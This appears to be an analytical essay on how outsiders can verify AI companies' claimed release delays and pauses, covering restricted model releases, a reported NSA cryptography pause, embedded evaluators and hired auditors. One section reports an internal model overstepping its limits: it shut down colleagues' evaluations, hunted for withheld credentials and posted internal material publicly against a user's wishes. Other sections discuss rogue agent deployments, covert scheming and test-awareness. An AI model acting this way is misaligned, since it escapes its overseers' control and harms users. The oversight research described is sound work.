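Lee (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that Anthropic maintained its motive was purely safety. The terms of the release give this some support. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic set aside $100 million in usage credits for them and other participants. A company that only wanted to ration scarce chips could have charged more or admitted fewer customers, without restricting how they used the model. But limited capacity may still have made the decision much easier, because if Anthropic couldn't have served many more customers anyway, it gave up little by turning them away.

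The restriction also failed to keep out unauthorized users. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a small group in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. The public had believed for two weeks that only approved partners had access.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, its first model of this class for the general public, and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) noted that this came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to go public, so it had a commercial reason to end the restriction. But because Anthropic had made safeguards its condition for wider release, outsiders could at least test them by attacking Fable 5. They had no agreed standard for judging the result, since the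 company hadn't said how strong the safeguards needed to be.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still gives misuse in cyberattacks and biology as the reason for having separate Fable models. This split weakens the capacity explanation, at least for the later models, because Anthropic now sells similar capabilities widely and restricts only the less guarded version.

Other developers also restrict access to some models. OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to a select group of institutions, and Google and Meta have held back video models over deepfakes and misinformation, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Releases Opus 4.7, Not as ‘Broadly Capable’ as Mythos AI*. OpenAI announced in September that it would soon release Astra broadly, but it limited the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*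 (2026). As restricted versions become an ordinary product for approved customers, outsiders have less reason to infer from a limited release that the company has given anything up.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In December 2026, outsiders couldn't even tell whether a pause had happened. On 2 December, eight companies supported the US government's call to replace current encryption with standards designed to resist quantum computers. Their statement, Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), is two sentences long and doesn't mention that two of the signatories had themselves found weaknesses in current encryption.

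The next day, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research (summarised in Faisal, 2026). Anonymous sources told the newspaper that the agency had made the request weeks earlier and wanted further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. At that point, neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request.

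The companies gave their own account on 5 December in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They said researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They announced no pause and endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

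VandeHei then reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (Axios, 2026) that the administration had asked the labs to pause this work, but that it was unclear whether all of them did. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

These accounts don't necessarily conflict. The NSA may have asked for a narrow pause without regarding it as slowing AI, and the companies may have agreed, refused or stopped only part of the work. Restricting access to findings is compatible with any of those responses. Outsiders can learn very little from a company's silence, because it would publish nothing whether it had stopped the research or was continuing it in secret.

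Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic’s cryptography statement says, and doesn’t* (2026), a blog post, went through the statement sentence by sentence and separated the claims readers can check from those they have to take on trust. The companies' promise to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027 is one of the easier claims to check, because anyone who connects to their public servers can see which encryption methods those servers accept. Outsiders can also test whether the companies' commercial models refuse to help attack widely used cryptography, but they can't test the internal models, which the companies promised to restrict too.

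By contrast, outsiders can't check the claim that the companies "promptly reported" the weaknesses, because the companies withheld the exact discovery timelines.

The US government could have checked the companies' account. According to the companies, its announcement of 2 December referred to their discoveries. If so, it has publicly acknowledged the findings, but not any pause. Secrecy is reasonable here because details could help an attacker. A complete break, though, would be easy to prove. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that, for an attack like the one Anthropic published in July on the HAWK signature scheme, researchers can share the code and let anyone confirm that it recovers secret keys. They could also prove it without sharing the code, by recovering a key that an outsider had chosen. But VandeHei reports that the labs had not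 cracked encryption and only believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, so they may have had nothing to demonstrate. A demonstration would also prove only that the weakness exists, not that anyone had stopped looking for more.

VandeHei adds that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" before release, mostly out of public view. So when a model is late, the company may have held it back because the government told it to, and outsiders can learn little from such a delay about whether the company would keep its own promises.

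### Withheld from the public but used inside

A model that the public can't use may still write code, run experiments and help to build its successor. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, because automating the work of their scarce researchers could extend their lead. Some systems might never be released. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders lack significant information about how companies use models internally, which also limits their own study.

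Anthropic's unusually detailed account of Mythos Preview shows how much can happen during this period. The company was worried enough to hold the first usable version back from its internal coding tools for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen quick assessments. The staff found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic made the model available for internal use on 24 February, the same day it replaced its pause commitment, and announced the model publicly six weeks later.

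The worst behaviour appeared only after that 24-hour check. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations that other staff were running. It also searched for credentials that Anthropic had chosen not to give it, and sometimes found them. Once, it posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes, so it affected the outside world before it was released. Anthropic admitted that it hadn't known how risky these early versions were when it first deployed them internally.

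Anthropic could have released the model to everyone in April or kept it from customers for another year, and neither choice would have prevented these incidents. To judge risks like these, outsiders need to know when internal use began and what limits applied. The public release date tells them neither. (Whether the company is still training the model is a separate question, and answering it would require measurements of computer use.)

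Some disclosures cover internal models, but they usually arrive late. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some internal models, but months can pass between reports. In the meantime, Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to explain how a significantly more capable model changes its risk assessment unless it releases that model. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without a general release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex described how the company monitored internal use, but it was published when the model was released. California also requires large developers to submit summaries of certain risks from internal use to the state.

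Stix and colleagues propose that developers write system cards before internal deployment and share them with selected staff and government agencies. A card for Mythos Preview would have been due by 24 February. Anthropic's tests missed the model's worst behaviour, so the card would have left it out and needed updates as the incidents came in.

### What would make a claimed delay credible

Four kinds of evidence would help outsiders to judge such claims, and none of the five cases had all of them.

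| Case | Release date known in advance | Condition for ending the delay | Visible cost | Outside witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | No | Loose: OpenAI watched for misuse between stages | Small, since OpenAI was not selling the model | Researchers who built their own version could judge the danger |
| First Claude, 2022 | No | Published only afterwards: a smaller gap to the best public models | Large, but only in hindsight | None known |
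| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Roughly: early summer, then "next week" | More safety tests, with no stated pass mark | Some ground lost to rivals | None named when OpenAI announced the delay |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | No | Safeguards, with no stated standard | Lost sales, if Anthropic had the capacity to make them | Partners and testers could judge the danger but not the motive |
| Cryptography research, 2026 | Not applicable | None announced | Unknown | The US government, largely in secret |

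Companies keep release dates private partly because rivals would use them. A developer could keep its release plan private but let outsiders check it later by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the document. Nobody can reconstruct the plan from the string, but once the company publishes the plan, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the text hasn't changed. The plan would have to include some random text, because otherwise a rival could try every plausible date until one matched. The company could still cheat by publishing hashes of ten different plans and revealing only the most convenient plan, so it would be better to deposit a single plan with a named outside body. For an open-weight model, the company could also deposit a hash of the weights. If OpenAI had done this in July 2025, anyone who downloaded its model in August could have checked whether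 the weights had changed during the delay.

A company that gives a reason for holding back a model should also give a condition that somebody can test. If it promises only to wait "until the model is safe", it can resume whenever it likes. A testable condition would be to wait until outside testers have spent 500 hours attacking the filters without finding a universal jailbreak. A fixed period is easy to check but proves less. Outsiders can check that Anthropic's security delay lasts the full six weeks, but the security work may not be finished by then.

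A costly delay is stronger evidence of a safety concern because the cost helps to rule out other motives. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is too dangerous to release, and that the company would withhold a dangerous model 90% of the time. If the company is so short of chips that it would also withhold a harmless model 60% of the time, learning that it withheld this one raises the probability of danger only to 60% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)). If it has plenty of chips and would withhold a harmless model only 10% of the time, the probability rises to 90%. These figures are invented, but they show why outsiders would learn more from a company's capacity forecasts than from another statement about its values.

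Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead "at many points" for its mission. Outsiders can't check most of that from public evidence. They would need someone who had seen the planned release date, the capacity forecasts and the safeguard tests before the company announced its decision. That person would also have to be free to report any difference between the reasons staff discussed and the reason the company gave. Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, and they could fill this role.

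## What can evaluators working inside a company see and say?

To check a developer's account from the inside, an evaluator must be able to read the plans, test results and logs and tell the public what they contain. Since 2025, developers have let outside evaluators see far more than before, but evaluators' freedom to publish has not grown as much. In the most detailed assessment so far, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

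### Tests of finished models

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 through an API, the kind of connection that software customers use, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. METR didn't have enough hard tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities, so it also relied on past trends and a little extra evidence from Anthropic. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

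More tasks would have improved the estimate, but the test would still have come late. A developer may have promised to stop training or restrict internal deployment, but it has already decided whether to do so by the time an evaluator receives a finished model.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of this kind could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. One of the two models involved was still unreleased, so a pre-release test would not normally have been run on it. Apollo added that much of the risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model, and that models may recognise when someone is testing them. The argument is sound, though Apollo has an interest in its conclusion because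 it hopes to become an embedded evaluator.

### Reading the private version

In October 2025, METR published a review of a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other internal material. It also answered written questions and let METR interview staff. METR could therefore compare the company's private reasoning with the version Anthropic planned to publish.

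METR still had to assume that Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith. It acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer trying to manipulate the review.

Repeated reviews help evaluators a little. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, it also used private information from an earlier review, so it could compare the new material with what it had already seen. The review also gave METR some influence over Anthropic's corrections to the public report. METR (2026) said it would publish another review if the corrections changed its opinion.

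Evaluators also began to test how companies supervise their own models. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. Later in 2026, an outside review at OpenAI also found gaps in internal monitoring, and the company acted on them.

### A pilot with four companies

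METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start small ones but couldn't make them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

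Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers), and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed internal use during a fixed period rather than waiting for a release, so a company couldn't avoid the assessment by keeping a model in-house.

METR wrote a private report for each company, the company decided which private facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit some reports for approval.

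But any company could leave the pilot without the public knowing, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its private information. If five companies joined and one left after seeing an embarrassing private report, the public would read about four and wouldn't know that a fifth had taken part. Silent exits would also make the industry look safer than it is, because the companies with the worst findings have the strongest reason to leave.

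Companies could also redact or anonymise private details, and METR flagged these changes only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. Some colourful supporting details were removed without any note to readers.

METR openly acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with companies influenced the terms it accepted, including the silent exit option, and its willingness to argue about redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. The terms were tolerable for a first survey of an industry-wide risk, but they would be poor for checking whether a particular company had broken a promise, because a finding that it had would necessarily be unflattering.

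### Anthropic invites METR inside

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. He called this "the key step for *verifiability* of any pacing commitments" and wanted governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

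Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) described "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which would publish the results of its risk assessments. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the team had six members, and that Anthropic gave them company equipment and a workspace but could require redactions of certain sensitive findings. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, described the access as close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team and reported that the company could not veto publication of the risk analysis.

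Giving up the veto was a real concession. Five days after the announcement, METR published a review it had agreed to under the older terms. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions during the company's review. But readers learn less from a favourable review when the company could have suppressed an unfavourable one. They would need to know how many reviews the company had blocked, which a company with a veto can also keep secret.

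Working on company equipment lets evaluators use Anthropic's own tools and lets the company keep its secrets on its own systems. It presumably also lets Anthropic record what evaluators open, which could discourage them from looking into things the company would rather they left alone.

### The November assessment as a test

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August, about a month before Amodei's pledge, until 29 October. Bot Mutiny reports that the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

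Two and a half people working for eleven weeks add up to about half a year of one person's time. That seems enough to answer one well-defined question, such as how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. It would not be enough to follow every training run, release decision and safeguard at a company like Anthropic.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports the same duration and number of interviews. He adds that the team saw performance data for unreleased models but didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic also announced its new arrangement only two weeks before the team finished, so the assessment only partly tests what near-employee access allows.

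METR's assessment is a better test of what evaluators can publish. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on that material. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted information.

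The redactions in METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 were much less important, and none affected METR's conclusions. Sato, a METR staff member, wrote on LessWrong that they covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report.

The change probably has more to do with the kind of evidence METR was using than with the two companies. An evaluator who tests a model can publish the score without revealing how the company built it. But when an evaluator studies why a company's research has sped up, much of the best evidence would also help rivals speed up theirs. Anthropic gave this reason for the redactions, which it said were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The explanation is plausible, and anyone who wants slower AI progress should give it some weight.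 But Anthropic would also have a commercial reason to hide the same facts, and readers can't tell whether each redaction was necessary.

### What readers gain and what they have to trust

Anthropic hadn't published the doubt in the private August report that Brinsa described, but the public learned of it from METR. A company also has a reason to keep the private and public versions of a report consistent if it expects an outsider to read both.

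The disclosure about redactions also lets readers of the November assessment know that they are missing most of the best evidence and treat the conclusions accordingly. In the pilot report, METR could have left out details without readers noticing.

Readers still have to trust that the data Anthropic supplied were genuine and reasonably complete. They also have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Another competent team might have interpreted the same evidence differently, and readers can't tell by how much.

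An evaluator would need much less judgement to check some pause commitments. Suppose a developer promises not to run any training job above a certain size in March. An evaluator with access to all its computers could read the logs and report whether such a job ran. Competitors would learn little from that report, and any competent reader of the logs would probably reach the same conclusion. The main difficulty would be making sure that there are no other computers and that no logs are missing. Embedded evaluators may therefore be better at confirming that a company paused than at deciding whether it had crossed the threshold that required a pause. METR's November assessment dealt with the threshold question, which is the harder of the two.

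Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that evaluators should concentrate on verification yet. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and that evaluators would do more good by investigating open questions and publishing the evidence. Outsiders would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they could form their own view of what the evidence meant. Publishing the evidence also lets scientists judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only a verdict, a company can hire a friendly evaluator and few people will be able to tell.

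She cites METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack as a good but imperfect example. METR published its methods but not its code or prompts, and she thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. She also accepts that companies will need to redact some material to protect their intellectual property. METR published the Anthropic assessment six weeks later, and the redactions left it well short of this standard.

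Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. If a second team could repeat METR's work with the same private data and publish its own conclusion, readers would no longer depend on METR's judgement alone, and Anthropic wouldn't have to reveal anything more to the public. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face about Hugging Face becoming an evaluator, and is already working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

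### Has OpenAI followed?

Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would also give embedded evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for what it called a first phase, but by the end of the month it had not fully kept the pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the agreements fell short of what Altman had promised.

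Evaluators working inside a company differ from its employees mainly in who decides what they can see. OpenAI gives each evaluator "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what the evaluation needs. These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. This goes much deeper than an ordinary pre-release test, but METR couldn't necessarily look into something odd it noticed in a different run, as an employee could.

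Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training gave models an incentive to work covertly against the company, whether tests or internal use have revealed any attempts, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo plans to publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential material, even material that supports a conclusion, but can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

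One of Apollo's terms would limit what it could tell outsiders about a pause. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI announced a delay for safety testing, and three engineers told Apollo that the real problem was a shortage of chips, Apollo would need documents or data to support their account, or OpenAI's formal confirmation, before publishing it. If OpenAI refused to confirm the account, Apollo could disclose the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but not what the engineers had said.

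There is a reasonable case for this rule, because employees may be wrong and might speak less freely if evaluators could publish their casual remarks. But the rule most restricts what evaluators can report about motives, which often leave little trace in data and are easier to learn about through conversation.

Goodfire's role is further from independent oversight. Goodfire will study how OpenAI's models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer, though it also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

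OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its promise under an accord with the White House, and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. Mowshowitz reads this as a sign that the company is retreating to the weaker commitment, but hopes that the pilot will lead to the stronger one. If OpenAI intends a second phase, it could show this by naming a date for employee-level access.

### Can METR afford to upset Anthropic?

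SE Gyges's essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* criticises METR for its social ties to Anthropic, its small staff, and its reliance on access that the company can revoke. These criticisms apply to some extent to most possible evaluators, because few people understand frontier models without having worked or socialised with the people who build them.

The financial safeguards are fairly strong. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It doesn't take money from AI companies, and can't accept donations made by frontier AI companies' employees or at their direction. Its policy is to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

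METR uses large amounts of free model access from the companies it assesses, for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. This saves it money and makes it somewhat dependent on them. It also has other resources, including commitments of about $71 million that it raised in the six months to August 2026.

These rules don't cover friendship, shared beliefs or the hope of being invited back. METR also helped develop the idea behind safety frameworks and publicly called it promising in 2023, so it is now assessing companies that adopted an approach it promoted. Its account of the pilot shows that relationships can affect an evaluator's choices even when no money is exchanged.

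But METR's criticism of the February Risk Report was awkward for Anthropic, and so was its later finding on the threshold for automated AI research. One wouldn't expect this work from an evaluator that had simply been captured. It shows that METR will contradict Anthropic on an important question, though it doesn't show what METR might have left out.

The objection about staff is partly about numbers. METR lists about 25 technical staff besides its leaders. If the six people at Anthropic all came from that group, they would be almost a quarter of it, and METR also has work to do at OpenAI. It can hire more people with the money it has raised, but new staff need time to learn how a company's systems work. Until then, Anthropic's own employees will nearly always know more than the evaluators about where to look.

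The risk that Anthropic will revoke access is harder to reduce. Anthropic announced the arrangement publicly, so it would probably attract criticism if it openly expelled METR. It could more easily answer requests slowly, narrow the next assessment or choose a different evaluator. A fixed-term agreement would help, especially if it let METR announce any early ending or refusal. In the pilot, the four companies could leave silently.

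Security could also give a company a respectable reason to restrict access. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. An evaluator with secrets from several developers would be an even more attractive target, so companies can reasonably insist that some data never leave their own systems. This risk wouldn't justify keeping the data from evaluators who work on those systems.

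### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside employees at banks. Both learn more from being present than they could from published accounts. But banks are legally required to accept supervision, while AI evaluators are there because the company agreed to it. The differences are clearest for the federal examiners who supervise US national banks.

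| | Federal examiners at a US national bank | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for being there | Law | The company's voluntary commitment |
| Access to information | Can examine all the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath | Near-employee access, on terms agreed with the company |
| Response to a serious problem | The regulator can issue binding orders, impose fines and remove managers | METR can publish its conclusions |
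| Money | Mostly fees that the regulator charges banks | Donations, plus free use of AI models |
| What the public learns | Examination findings are mostly confidential, but formal enforcement orders are usually public | Conclusions, with the company's redactions |

Legal powers would most directly address the objection that a company can revoke its evaluators' access. A bank can't bar its examiners because it disliked their last report, and lying to them can be a crime. Anthropic's evaluators have no comparable power to make the company hand over a missing log. If they suspect that one exists, they can ask for it and, if the company refuses, perhaps tell the public.

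Working closely with a company can also weaken supervisors who have legal powers. Bank regulators try to limit this by moving lead examiners between banks every few years. METR could rotate its evaluators in a similar way, but it has so few technical staff that it would keep moving the people who knew a company's systems best.

Supervisors also have to use their powers. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. The public knew little about their warnings until the bank failed. In a similar case at an AI company, METR could warn the public earlier, but it could not order the company to change anything. A company that ignored the warning would face consequences only if its customers, investors, board or government acted.

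## Would hired auditors be independent and thorough enough?

METR can publish a warning about Anthropic, but its role is not to certify that the company meets a standard. External auditors do that by judging a developer's compliance against stated criteria. Six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026.

### The accord and its deadlines

Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the two-page text contains four commitments. The companies are to run internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal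 team is to check that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator is also to assess the controls. An independent committee of the board is to receive everyone's reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

If review by an evaluator is enough, a company might meet its commitment to outside review without an audit in the usual sense. OpenAI has already presented its November agreements with four evaluators as fulfilling its promise under the accord. But METR and Apollo will study particular risks at OpenAI, which is different from judging the company against a standard.

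The accord is voluntary, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), quote a line from the accord that leaves room for binding rules later: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". They also note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

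None of the four commitments is a promise to pause. An auditor hired under the accord would examine a company's controls, and would look at its pause commitment only if the company counted its safety framework among those controls.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some at a meeting with the government's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December, as Stan reported in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026). By the end of December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee by then to review compliance. (SpaceX appears in the December list because it now owns xAI.)

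The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for the standards, so a company may hire an auditor before either knows what the auditor will measure. The board committee may meet only weeks after the auditor starts, which is probably too early to have audit results to discuss.

The companies also haven't named any audit criteria beyond the standards each sets for itself. Stan points out that the audits have no deadline. The published commitments don't require a company to show the results to the public, or even to the task force. A bad finding goes to the board committee, which is supposed to get the problem fixed, but the accord sets no penalty if it doesn't. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so even independent directors depend on him for their seats.

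Other audit schemes settle these points in advance. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it isn't positive, the platform has a month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. The platforms still choose their own auditors, but they must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, so the public can see what the auditors concluded.

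### What an audit needs

Auditors can only check a promise specific enough that they could tell if the developer broke it. On the day of the signing, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told CNBC, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model." He may well have been describing something real, since OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model the day before. But an auditor couldn't test his statement, because it doesn't specify which models, for how long, or compared with what plan. An auditor could test a promise to run no reinforcement learning on a named model until the safety committee has approved a list of safeguards.

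The auditor also has to choose which evidence to examine. In September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security months before the attack on Hugging Face, and that executives had pushed for faster testing. Duball notes that the newspaper had seen company emails. An auditor who received only the final policies and test reports would probably have missed the staff concerns and the pressure for faster testing.

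Suppose a company runs 1,000 training jobs during a promised pause, and five of them break the promise. An auditor who examines 100 jobs chosen at random has about a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to examine about 450. If the company chooses the 100 jobs, the chance may be zero.

Random sampling works only if the list of jobs is complete. Financial auditors have the same problem with bank accounts, and deal with it by asking the bank. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after it emerged that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. According to the Financial Times, its auditor EY had for several years relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee, and had not checked with the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. An AI auditor could likewise ask a cloud provider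 how much computing power a developer used, and compare the answer with the developer's logs.

The auditor should also state how confident it is in its conclusion. Accountants distinguish "reasonable assurance", in which the auditor gives an opinion that the company complied, from "limited assurance", in which the auditor reports only that it found nothing to suggest otherwise. Limited assurance takes much less work. Readers who don't know the difference could easily mistake a limited review of a pause for proof that the pause happened.

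Finally, the report has to be specific enough for a board or regulator to act on. They could act, for example, on a finding that training resumed on 3 March, nine days before the company finished the required safeguards, but not on a finding that "governance could be strengthened".

### Could an audit find a breach that the company was hiding?

In January 2026, AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, and researchers from GovAI, Transluce, Oxford and elsewhere proposed four AI Assurance Levels. The levels differ in how much the auditor sees, for how long, and how much the result depends on the company's honesty. The proposal covers safety and security claims in general, so the last column of the table is an inference about pause commitments.

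| Level | Roughly what the auditor does | Would it find a concealed breach of a pause commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Audits particular systems for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | Only by luck, or if the company was careless |
| 2 | Examines the company as well as its models, with more private information and less reliance on the company's statements | Perhaps, if the breach left traces in ordinary records |
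| 3 | Moves towards continuous scrutiny and gives the company's own statements little weight | Probably, if the work ran on computers the auditor knew about |
| 4 | Verifies claims continuously, using methods meant to withstand deliberate deception | This is the level designed for it, though hidden computers would still be a problem |

Outside assessors of AI companies have usually reached about level 1 at best. AVERI and its co-authors recommended level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. They compared level 4 to what countries would need for a treaty, and nobody yet knows how to carry out a full level 4 audit. An auditor starting in January 2027 will therefore be poorly placed to catch a company that tries to deceive it.

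That may be less damaging than it sounds. A secret training run on a frontier model would require a lot of expensive equipment and many engineers, any of whom might talk. A company is more likely to break its promise openly within its own walls, by deciding that a run doesn't count as "further development" or that a model "may" meet a threshold but hasn't met it. These decisions leave minutes, messages and approvals. A level 2 auditor could read them and judge whether the interpretation was reasonable, which outsiders couldn't do in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

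### Checking a company against its own framework

For most pause commitments, the obvious criterion is the company's safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), by Homewood and colleagues, mostly at GovAI, describes how an outside body could check whether a company follows its framework. It sets out options for who does the review, what information the reviewer sees, how the reviewer judges compliance, what becomes public, how the findings affect development and deployment, and when reviews take place. For each question, it outlines minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive approaches, so a company could begin modestly and do more later.

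For OpenAI's pause on Astra, a reviewer could check each training job against the safeguards that the company had specified by that date. Some of this work would be almost clerical, but the reviewer would also have to decide whether the promise took effect when OpenAI said that Astra might have critical capabilities, or only when it declared the threshold met. If OpenAI alone decides what its framework means, the reviewer can do little more than confirm that the company followed its own interpretation. Publishing disputed interpretations before the review begins, along with the reviewer's opinion of them, would help.

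Reviewers should also be able to answer "can't tell". A company that has lost its training logs, or never kept them, shouldn't get the same mark as one whose logs show that it complied.

Anthropic's yearly compliance review covers only procedure, and since the company dropped its general pause commitment in February, the reviewer has had much less to check about pausing. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the findings of any of these reviews. The nearest thing is the list of lapses that the company itself reported in October 2024.

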